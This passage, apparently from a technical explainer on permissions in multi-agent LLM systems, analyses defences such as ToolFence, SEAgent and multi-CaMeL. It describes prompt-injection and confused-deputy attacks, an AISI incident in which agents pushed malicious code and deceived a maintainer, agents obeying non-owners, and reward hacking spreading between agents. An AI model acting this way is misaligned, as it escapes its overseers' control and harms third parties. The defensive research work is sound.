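ActGov's rules also transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues built the rules from half of the attack cases in each collection and tested them on the other half. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks even without an attack. An operator who adds unfamiliar tools will probably have to rebuild the rules.

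Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence on ASB with parts removed, using another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no defence, 24.0% with ToolFence minus its argument checks, and 5.1% with the full system. Many attacks therefore used a permitted tool but changed a value, such as the recipient of a payment. Removing the LLM that approves additional steps hardly changed attack success, but it reduced task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than with no defence.

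In another experiment, the researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls and made the rules stricter one condition at a time. Rules that checked only the tool accepted 89% of these calls. Also checking the source of the arguments reduced this to 81%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and adding the number of uses reduced it to under 2%. The last two conditions had large effects partly because the researchers had deliberately added calls made at the wrong stage and repeat calls made after the permitted uses had run out.

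All five calls that still got through came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. Checking where a value came from cannot help when the user has been deceived. The AgentLAB attacks show a related limit. An attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing LLM may then approve it.

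### A shell contains most other tools

Permission to use a general shell in effect grants many other permissions, as the case of the agent that killed its own loop showed. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that an agent with shell access can still change files even when the operator has denied it the write and edit tools, because the filters check tool names and not what a command does.

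Rules about arguments partly limit what an agent can run. Claude Code can deny every shell command that starts with a certain program's name, but the rule checks only the text of the command, not what happens inside a script that a permitted command starts. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a stricter method for commands that need approval. Each approval applies to the exact command, the directory, the environment settings and the contents of the files involved, and any later change cancels it. If OpenClaw cannot tie an approval to these details, it refuses the command. By default, it also refuses when nobody is available to approve.

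A narrower tool may not solve the problem either. The designers of the team of five could replace the coder's shell with a tool that takes no arguments and only runs the project's tests. But the coder writes the tests, and a test is a program that can do anything its environment permits. To stop the coder from releasing its own work, the designers have to run the tests in a sandbox with no production credentials and no network connection to the production system.

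### Reading and sending

Some tools are dangerous only in combination. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise a Slack conversation. One of the messages tells the agent to find a private document in a cloud drive and send it to an outside address. The agent can leak the document only if it can both read the drive and send messages.

A rule that blocks sending once the agent has read something private would also block legitimate requests, such as a user asking the agent to answer an email and attach a file from the drive. Agentao could express such a rule as a condition on the state of the run. The legitimate request and the attack involve the same two steps but differ in who chose the recipient and the file. ToolFence can allow the reply because the user's request points to both, and refuse the message to the outside address because only the planted text named it.

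OpenClaw's documentation describes a simpler solution for an agent that serves a family's group chat. The agent can read files, but it can send messages only to the current conversation. A planted instruction therefore cannot make it send a file to a stranger, although anything the agent can read may end up in the family chat.

Designers can also give the two tools to different agents. This helps only if the reading agent cannot persuade the sending agent to pass the document on. The next section covers this problem.

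### Hostile tool descriptions

Many agents connect to tools on outside servers, and whoever runs the server writes the tools' descriptions. The harness puts these descriptions in the prompt before the agent has called anything. A description can therefore carry a prompt injection even if the agent never uses the tool.

Blocking calls to a suspicious tool leaves its description in the prompt, where it can still influence how the agent uses other tools. Hiding the tool at the visibility level prevents this by removing the description as well. A planning mode that shows every tool but permits only reading would therefore leave the agent exposed to this influence.

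An agcannot use a tool without some description of it, so the tools it needs cannot be hidden from it. ToolFence shows the agent a list of outside descriptions, but gives the LLM that writes the permissions only a reviewed list of the tools, their arguments and their effects. A hostile description can lead the agent to propose a bad call, but it cannot create permission for that call. In the MCPTox tests with Qwen3-max, 6.1% of attacks still succeeded. The method assumes that somebody has reviewed each tool and labelled its effects correctly, but a server can change what its tool does after the review.

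### Access wider than the task

A permission can be too broad even when no attacker is involved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered such a case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

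Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions. It also could not establish to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

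Bhushan calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, by contrast, an agent defeats a security control, and no agent here broke out of its sandbox. AISI had granted internet access for one purpose, but the permission covered almost any use. Nor did the prompt tell the agents to limit their use of the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its scope, but agents acted the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

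AISI is now adding the fine-grained network controls it already used in its other evaluations to these tests, and requiring staff to justify internet access each time. A list of approved websites would help but would not be enough, because sites that host code for download usually accept contributions too. Restricting the credentials that the harness supplies would not have been enough either, since the agent opened its own accounts. For a task that only requires downloads, the controls would have to let an agent fetch files but stop it from registering accounts, posting messages or submitting code.

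## When one agent gets another to use its permissions

An agent that lacks a permission may still use it indirectly by asking an agent that has it. An agent or program that carries out such a request is called a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time in the 1970s.

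The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics on the company's authority and debugging output on the user's, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between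 two authorities, but some programs soon needed more.

Hardy's solution was for the user to give the compiler a capability token for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no token for it.

### A release that nobody authorised

In the team of five, the same failure takes four steps:

1. The researcher reads a web page on which an attacker has written that version 4.3 of the login service must go live at once.
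2. The researcher reports to the lead that version 4.3 is urgent.
3. The lead assigns the release to the deployer.
4. The deployer calls its release tool, and the harness accepts the call.

Every step follows the permissions table, and the team needs all these permissions for ordinary work. Most checks on the release tool concern only the deployer and the software. They confirm that the right agent is calling, that the credential covers the login service, and that version 4.3 has passed its tests. The exception is the rule that the user must have named the version, which would stop this release because it checks where the request came from.

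*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource, a confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

In the example, the party behind the request is the author of a web page, who has no rights in the system at all.

Reid and colleagues consider LLM agents particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Surapani and colleagues add that the hostile request arrives as text inside a document, whereas Tymshare's compiler received an explicit file name. In their example, an agent with a read-only job passes a payment request from an email to a finance agent, but the read-only limit does not carry over. The payment service receives a valid credential and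 cannot detect the problem.

### Orders from people other than the owner

If models could reliably tell who was entitled to give an order, the deployer could simply refuse. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this with six OpenClaw agents running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a shell without tool restrictions and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, often by giving orders to agents they did not own:

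- Two agents carried out most of a non-owner's requests to list, create and transfer files, even when the requests did nothing for the owner.
- One agent gave a non-owner who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person.
- Another refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.
- A non-owner changed their display name to the owner's. The agent noticed in the existing channel, because the account's ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory and instruction files and reassigned administrative access.

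The case closest to the hostile web page involved a shared rulebook. A non-owner persuaded an agent to store a link to the rulebook in its memory, then later edited the rulebook. Following the new instructions, the agent removed people from the Discord server and tried to get another agent to shut down. It also sent the link to a fellow agent without being asked.

Agents refused many other requests. One rejected more than 14 variants of a message with fake administrator tags, and another refused to alter email records directly on a disk it had access to. The study looked for failures and did not estimate how often they happen. Still, several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one found the private-channel method. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a refusal by the model is a poor substitute for a permission check.

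### Intersecting permissions along the chain

One candidate rule allows an action only if everyone in the chain of requests has permission for it. The permissions of the three agents are:

- Researcher: R = {read the web, message the lead}
- Lead: L = {edit the task list, message the other four, create agents}
- Deployer: D = {release, message the lead}

For the attack, R ∩ L ∩ D = ∅, so the harness blocks the release. But it also blocks a release ordered by the user, whose permissions U include everything the team can do. The user's request goes through the lead to the deployer, and U ∩ L ∩ D = ∅. The lead has no release permission, so no release it requests can go through. The lead asks the deployer because it cannot release anything itself, so the rule defeats the purpose of dividing the work.

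The designers could give the lead permission to authorise releases without giving it the release tool. If L′ is the lead's enlarged set, then U ∩ L′ ∩ D = {release}, and the user's order goes through. Whether the attack also succeeds depends on whether the researcher is part of the chain. The researcher never asked for a release and only sent a report, as it does on every job. If only assignments count, the chain runs from the user through the lead to the deployer, and the attack succeeds. If reports count too, the harness blocks the attack, but it also blocks any release the user ordered if the lead has first read a report from the researcher.

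| Whose permissions the harness intersects | Attack | User's order, no research | User's order after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| User and deployer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Everyone in the chain | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Everyone, lead may authorise, only assignments count | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Everyone, lead may authorise, reports count | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

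Limiting an agent to actions that both it and its user are permitted to take stops an intern from reading salaries through the agent. It doesn't stop the attack here, because the user who started the run is allowed to release software. None of these rules distinguishes the attack from a legitimate release that follows some research.

### Labels that survive paraphrase

The harness could instead track where a request came from and refuse a release if the request originated on a web page. But agents rewrite what they read. If the page demands an immediate upgrade, the researcher might report that "the maintainers recommend moving to 4.3 today", and a program that searches for copied text may find nothing. The harness also cannot rely on the researcher to mark the sentence as untrusted, because the researcher may have believed the page.

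A label survives paraphrase if ordinary software attaches it to everything an agent writes after reading untrusted material. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), the software that connects agents to a data source assigns the labels, and no agent can remove one by declaring the data harmless. But once the lead agent has read one labelled report, the label spreads to all its later assignments, including those the user ordered.

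ToolFence, which checks the source of each argument in a tool call, avoids some of this by tracking exact values, such as version numbers, that stay the same when a model rewrites the text around them. A claim that a release is urgent is harder to track this way because the model can reword it.

### The mandatory access control framework of January 2026

The most detailed design of this kind is SEAgent, from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It uses mandatory access control, in which every program must follow central rules that it cannot waive.

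**The formal model.** The model has sets of agents, tools, users and databases. An agent is a function that takes its context and whatever has just arrived, and returns a set of actions and a reply. An action is either a tool call (agent, tool, arguments) or a message (sender, recipient, text). A round starts with a user's query q and ends when no agent produces another action. If T_q is the smallest set of actions needed to answer the query, privilege escalation means that some agent takes an action τ with

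τ ∉ T_q

In the example, the lead's message to the deployer and the release are both escalations. The definition is very broad, since a needless but harmless web search would also count. It cannot be used as a check, because nobody has a list of T_q in advance.

Ji and colleagues derive five types of attack from the ways information enters or moves through the model:

1. A malicious user puts instructions in a query (direct prompt injection).
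2. A tool returns text with planted instructions (indirect prompt injection).
3. A database that an agent searches for background contains planted instructions.
4. An agent sends instructions to another agent that has more permissions (the confused deputy).
5. An unverified agent from a third party misuses its own tools.

**The policies.** SEAgent keeps a graph of each round. When an agent calls a tool or messages another agent, it adds an arrow from the caller or sender, and when a tool returns a result, it adds an arrow back to the agent. Each tool has fixed labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is personal and whether the output is trusted or "unfiltered". Agents and databases have trust labels too. Before a tool runs, the software looks for forbidden paths in the graph. The tested version had four rules, all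 of which deny the call:

| Information comes from | It leads to a call to |
|---|---|
| An external tool with unfiltered output | A tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes |
| A highly sensitive tool that returns personal data | The tool that sends email |
| An unfiltered database | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unfiltered agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

In the team of five, the path runs from the web page through the researcher, the lead and the deployer to the release tool. The first rule should deny this release but not one that the user orders without any research. It would also deny a release that the user ordered if the researcher had read the web in the same round, because the graph has the same path. SEAgent thus gives the same results as the last row of the intersection table, without needing to give the lead a new permission.

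The published algorithm has a flaw that affects this path. The rules use a wildcard for whatever lies between the two ends, which Ji and colleagues intend to cover indirect routes. But the algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length, so the wildcard matches exactly one node. An implementation that followed the algorithm literally would miss a route through three agents.

A rule can also allow a call or have SEAgent ask the user about it. SEAgent checks the most specific rules first, applies the first one that matches, and allows any call that matches none. When asked, the user can choose to always allow the pattern, which creates a permanent exception.

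On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, 0.8% against an earlier system called IsolateGPT and none against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another collection of planted instructions, between 7% and 80% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded against SEAgent.

These figures cover planted instructions in tool results and databases. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for the confused deputy, so they used a case study. A user installs a search agent whose hidden prompt tells it to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. Without SEAgent, the lock agent opened the door. SEAgent blocked the call under its fourth rule because the search agent was labelled "unfiltered". The case shows that SEAgent can block this kind of attack but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

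SEAgent wrongly blocked two ordinary single-agent tasks, both of which needed three or more tools. In each, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. That would remove the false alarms but also reopen a route for attackers, since almost anyone can edit Wikipedia.

SEAgent clears each agent's context after every round, and another LLM picks which earlier material to bring back. With this memory system on, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3% overall and from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks with two tools. The time for a one-tool task rose from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. In longer conversations between several agents, the memory system cut the amount of text processed by 32% to 39%, and the agents met slightly more of their goals. But those runs used no labels or policies, so they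 do not show how often the rules would obstruct a real team. The reported delay of 3 to 6 milliseconds for policy checks does not show this either.

The protection also depends on correct labels. An LLM and human reviewers labelled 80 tools separately and agreed least on sensitivity. For example, the LLM rated a tool for opening web pages as low, while the reviewers rated it as moderate. A mistake like this can mean that the rules don't apply to a tool when they should.

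### Signed delegation from the user

The harness can require proof that the user authorised the action instead of tracing the request back to its source. Suppose the user's software signs a grant that allows one release of version 4.2 of the login service. The deployer's harness checks the signature and compares the grant with the call. If a web page contains an instruction to release version 4.3 and the lead passes it on, however reworded, the harness rejects the call because neither the page nor the lead can produce a signed grant for that version.

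This works well for requests that the user foresaw. If the user says "fix the login bug and release the fix", the version to be released does not exist yet. The user can sign again when it does, which takes time and attention, or sign a broader grant for any version that passes the tests. The broader grant would also allow the attacker's version 4.3 to be released.

In DelegateGuard, a broader grant can still limit what an agent does. Each grant names a holder, a purpose, the kinds of data involved, and the permitted operations and destinations. It also limits further delegation and can be revoked. In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract that contains an instruction to send its restrictive terms to an outside address. The grant allows only a reply to the user, so DelegateGuard's monitor blocks the outside message. In tests on 45 attacked cases, one open model proposed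 the attacker's action 42 times and another 44 times, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a study of 90 longer runs, the leak rate fell from 84% to 20% with every task completed.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders, such as a production release. If the coder has been tricked into putting a secret in the login page, a valid grant to release that page will publish the secret. The guarantee also depends on whoever writes the first grant. The prototype uses templates for that grant and does not infer the user's intentions from free text.

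A valid signature shows where an approval came from, but doesn't establish that the action is permitted. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a team with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approves actions and an executor that carries them out. They replaced the validator with a compromised program that forged approvals. Every unsafe task ran when there were no further checks, and none ran when the system required both a signed token and a separate policy check. When the attacker also had the signing key, the token check alone stopped none of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check alone stopped all of them.

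That policy could separate all 60 test tasks into safe and unsafe using only the action and the resource. The release in the team of five is harder to classify because the same action on the same service can be right or wrong depending on who wanted it.

In another experiment, closer to the case of the hostile web page, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The validator approved no unsafe tasks, even without the other checks, but the forgery led it to reject 49% of the legitimate ones. Adding a model that removed claims of approval before the text reached the validator cut wrongful rejections to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them.

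### *Delegation Without Trust*

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes that in all such systems, an agent must be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it even when an attacker fully controls its output. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a security product that the paper describes as a practical version of its principles.

They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen credential, an agent that acquires extra permissions and a compromised subordinate agent. From these they derive eight requirements:

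- Every permission traces back to a grant from a person.
- Delegation can only narrow permissions (the section on creating agents covers this rule).
- A credential works only for the agent that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Revoking a permission takes effect promptly.
- A tamper-evident log links each action to its chain of delegation.
- Software outside the model makes every decision.

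Dantuluri and Sundi then examined the default settings of three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran LangGraph with a scripted stand-in for the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The three frameworks met none of the requirements, and MCP met some, most of them only partly. These results apply only to the defaults, since developers can add their own controls to all four.

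The paper also presents a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues signed tokens and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subordinate could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The larger figure is the total number of actions in the simulated environment. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

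None of these tests used a live model. The paper neither connects the broker to the frameworks it criticises nor releases the broker's code, and the results are for the broker, not LLM Shield. The results still show that checking a token adds little overhead and that narrow tokens limit the damage a compromised agent can do.

They show less about the confused deputy, which Dantuluri and Sundi define as an agent that has the authority for an action but uses it in a way nobody intended. Their broker can refuse an action outside the agent's grant. But if the lead believes a hostile page and tells the deployer to release the login service, the broker would allow the release because the deployer has a valid grant for it.

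## Permission to send and read messages

The researcher in the team of five has no channel to the deployer, yet an instruction from a hostile web page reached the deployer through the researcher's report and the lead's assignment. The message column of the permissions table hides this risk because it only lists who may write to whom. Messaging involves at least five separate rights:

| Right | What it allows | Who holds it in the team of five |
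|---|---|---|
| Send | Putting text into another agent's context | The lead towards the other four, and each of them towards the lead |
| Read | Seeing what another agent has done or written | The watcher, through the logs |
| Instruct | Giving orders that the receiver should carry out | The lead towards the other four |
| Discover | Learning that another agent exists | The lead, and the watcher through the logs |
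| Address the user | Asking or telling the user something directly | The lead |

The first four rights are relations between agents, so designers can draw each one as a directed graph. An arrow from a to b means that a holds the right over b. Text can then pass directly from a to b if

(a, b) ∈ Send or (b, a) ∈ Read

By this rule, reading the logs also exposes the watcher to text from the researcher, the coder and the deployer.

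The right to instruct is the hardest to enforce. The harness can refuse to deliver a message, but once it delivers one, the model decides whether to treat it as an order or as information. Software can still limit the effect of an order, for example by never counting it as the user's approval.

Permission to message the user matters most when the lead agent is at fault. The watcher can halt a deceived lead, but it cannot tell the user why.

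### Hub, chain and mesh

The team of five is arranged as a hub, so every message goes to or from the lead. In a chain, each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours. In a full mesh, any agent can write to any other. The table counts each direction as a separate link.

| Shape | Links for n agents | 5 agents | 1,000 agents | Longest route between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | n − 1 | 4 | 999 | n − 1 steps, forwards only |
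| Two-way chain | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 1,998 | n − 1 steps |
| Hub | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 1,998 | 2 steps |
| Full mesh | n(n − 1) | 20 | 999,000 | 1 step |

In a two-way chain, a hub or a mesh, text from any agent can eventually reach any other, regardless of the number of links. These layouts differ in how many agents handle the text on the way, and so in how many places a check could catch a problem. To cut agents off from one another, designers have to block messages in a whole direction. In a one-way chain of five agents, text can travel between only 10 of the 20 ordered pairs of sender and receiver.

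A hub of 1,000 agents needs few links, but the lead is at one end of all 1,998 and would have to read everything. Real designs often fall between a hub and a network where every agent can message every other. Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes a shop's support team with agents for triage, orders, returns and fraud. The orders and returns agents can pass customers directly to each other, because going back through triage would take an extra turn and might lose context. The returns agent can pass a case to the fraud agent, which cannot pass it on. The design uses 7 of the 12 possible links.

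Adding message links between agents does not guarantee that they share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and split the decisive facts among them. After discussion, the majority chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs with most models and in about 85% with Mythos 5. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

### How real systems state the limits

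An early version of these limits appeared in AutoGen, one of the frameworks that Dantuluri and Sundi examined. AG2's *FSM Group Chat* (2024) explains how a developer could list which agents may speak after each agent. In its example, the list permits 7 of the 20 possible transitions between a user, a planner, an engineer, an executor and a critic. A manager then chooses the next speaker from those permitted. If the developer supplies no list, any agent may follow any other. The limits were meant to avoid wasted text and poor results in larger teams, not to stop attacks. The number of possible transitions grows quadratically with team size, not exponentially as AG2 states, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number.

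AG2, one of AutoGen's two successors, has put the old package into maintenance mode. *Migration · Group Chat* describes the replacement, in which a central program checks every message against a transition graph and a separate setting determines how much of the conversation each agent sees. Microsoft built the other successor, Agent Framework, with AutoGen's core team. It gives an agent one handoff tool for each link the developer has declared, so the agent has no tool for handing work to anyone else. But all the agents share one transcript, so the links don't limit what each agent can read. In .NET, the developer has to declare every link, while in Python, every agent can hand off to every other if the developer declares none.

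OpenClaw's *Session tools* describes separate tools for listing sessions (running conversations), reading their transcripts and sending messages to them. By default, an agent can see its current session and the sessions of subordinate agents it has started. Operators can narrow this to the current session or widen it to every session of every agent, but sandboxed agents never get more than the default. OpenClaw marks each message from another agent as not coming from the user. It also limits the exchange after a reply to five turns unless the operator changes the setting.

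The operator must also enable an allowlist before different agents can message each other. *Agent-to-Agent Communications*, one operator's account of a ten-agent household system, shows a list of seven agents. Because the list names individual agents rather than pairs, the operator cannot use it to let the family's agent write to the main agent but not to the email agent.

The operator switched messaging off after a restricted agent asked the main agent for private emails and got them, an example of the confused deputy problem. When the operator restored messaging, only the main agent kept the tools for listing sessions and reading transcripts. The other agents rely on their instruction files to know whom to contact. A compromised agent therefore cannot look up the email agent's address, but it might guess the address because those in the operator's logs follow a simple pattern.

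The operator then tested the new setup with requests for private data. In all three tests that tried to get such data from the main agent, the restricted agent refused to pass the request on. The restricted agents did well, but their refusals left the main agent's own rules untested.

**Claude Code.** According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, a receiving session can accept messages, hold them for the user's approval or refuse them. If the user has not chosen a setting, Claude Code delivers a message when both sessions ask for permission before risky actions or both skip those prompts, and holds it when the two sessions differ. A held message expires after five minutes by default if nobody answers.

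A message between Claude Code sessions contains only text, not the sender's history or files. It cannot answer a permission prompt, and Claude Code does not run commands written in it. Two other limits depend on Claude following instructions. It should not change its settings at another session's request, and it should not ask another session to do something it is not permitted to do itself. The second instruction is meant to prevent the confused deputy problem, but a deceived model may not follow it.

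Users can turn off sending and receiving messages separately. But the same tool sends messages to other sessions and to the session's own subordinate agents, so denying it blocks both kinds of message.

**LiteLLM** is a gateway, a program that passes requests on to models and agents. LiteLLM's *Agent Permission Management* explains how an administrator can attach a list of permitted agents to an access key or a team. If both have a list, the key can reach only the agents on both lists. If neither has a list, the key can reach every agent. The gateway rejects calls to agents that aren't permitted and leaves them out when a program looks up the available agents. Agents that share a key have the same rights, so agents with different roles need different keys.

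### Fixing the route before the work starts

These lists apply to every task. A stricter defence is to work out for each task, before any agent reads outside material, which agents may hand work to which others. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity, which means a program can follow only the paths a policy set in advance.

Jha and colleagues proposed such a defence, ControlValve, in 2025. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. First, an LLM that sees only trusted information draws a graph of the permitted handovers and writes a plain-language rule for each. While the agents work, ordinary software checks each action against the graph, and another LLM judges whether the action follows the rule.

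Suppose the user asks the team of five whether the login service needs an update. The graph should contain only the route from the lead to the researcher and back, so ordinary software would block an order to the deployer, however persuasive the web page. If the user asks for research and then a release, the graph must include the link to the deployer, and the defence depends on the rule for that link and the LLM that applies it. If the first LLM writes the rule too loosely, a harmful order could reach the deployer at any point in the task.

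*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends another defence, CaMeL, from single agents to teams. In CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that fixes the steps. A second model, which has no tools, processes outside text. An instruction planted in that text may distort a summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.

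The researchers found that giving every agent this protection does not protect the team. In their test, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database. The lead agent had the details summarised, then pasted the summary into an instruction telling a third agent to send it to a colleague. A sentence planted in the database therefore reached the third agent's planning model as part of a trusted request, and the agent also sent the details to an outsider.

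They also prove that this weakness is general. If a hierarchy has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and agents can put the result of one call into the next, there is some user request for which the untrusted data can shape another agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message into instructions and data, and the receiver's planning model never sees the data. Software tracks where every value came from and rejects any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output, so an agent can pass on anything it has read, but only as data.

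Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models, using 949 attacked runs for each model and setting. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. With ordinary CaMeL, only nine attacks succeeded in 4,745 runs, so most of the measured benefit came from protecting the individual agents. Without a defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

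On a separate set of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL does not prevent an attacker from choosing between steps already in the plan. If the user asks the team to release version 4.3 provided the researcher finds it urgent, a hostile web page can still trigger the release. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation.

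*SafeFlow* (2026) instead controls what information flows between agents and intercepts unsafe paths. Across four collections of harmful tasks, it cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7% with the model DeepSeek, but *SafeFlow* offers no guarantee like multi-CaMeL's.

### Cheating that spreads through reading

An agent can also pick up bad practices from work it is merely allowed to read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

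Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also open a file showing their teammates' code, usually labeled with whether the system had accepted it.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. A single one was enough to change most models' behaviour:

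| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The 44% rate is much higher than the rate for agents working alone, probably because agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone raised cheating by single agents to 30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty file without it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

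Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. The label works as a kind of permission, but agents can also learn the method from the code, even when the code has been rejected.

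Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

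The planted cheater had six neighbours, at most about 3% of the 191 agents in its network that were not planted, so most of the 11% who cheated at first must have done so for some reason other than its influence. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty file, which suggests that seeing the failures led some agents to cheat. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem cheated.

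Even so, the networks show that a sparse graph offers limited protection. With six neighbours each, 256 agents have 1,536 links, about 2% of the 65,280 in a full mesh. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

Cutting off messages altogether would also have blocked warnings, which reduced cheating. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In the networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings were less effective once the system had already accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

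This is a reason for designers to restrict reading more than sending. A system could let agents see a teammate's work only after it has passed hidden tests, but let any agent send a warning. Vaid recommends the hidden tests but has not checked whether removing rejected work from the shared file stops the spread. Most of the experiments used one model, and all used programming problems with a single faulty test.

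### Channels without messages

The agents in Vaid's networks influenced one another through files and did not need a tool for sending messages. Any object that one agent can change and another can read creates such a channel:

a → b if there is an object o such that a can write to o and b can read o

If k agents can all read and write the same file, they have k(k − 1) indirect links, as many as in a full mesh. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shared a database, so a rule about direct messages would have covered only part of their communication. In the team of five, the coder cannot message the deployer directly, but it could write instructions into the release notes, which the deployer will read if the release tool returns them.

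An agent that can write to a shared file can send messages to everyone who can read it, so permission to write to the file should count as permission to send to those readers. Designers can give each agent a private area, or let agents write only fixed kinds of data, such as version numbers. Either measure makes it harder to pass on a planted instruction, although an agent can still encode a signal in a number.

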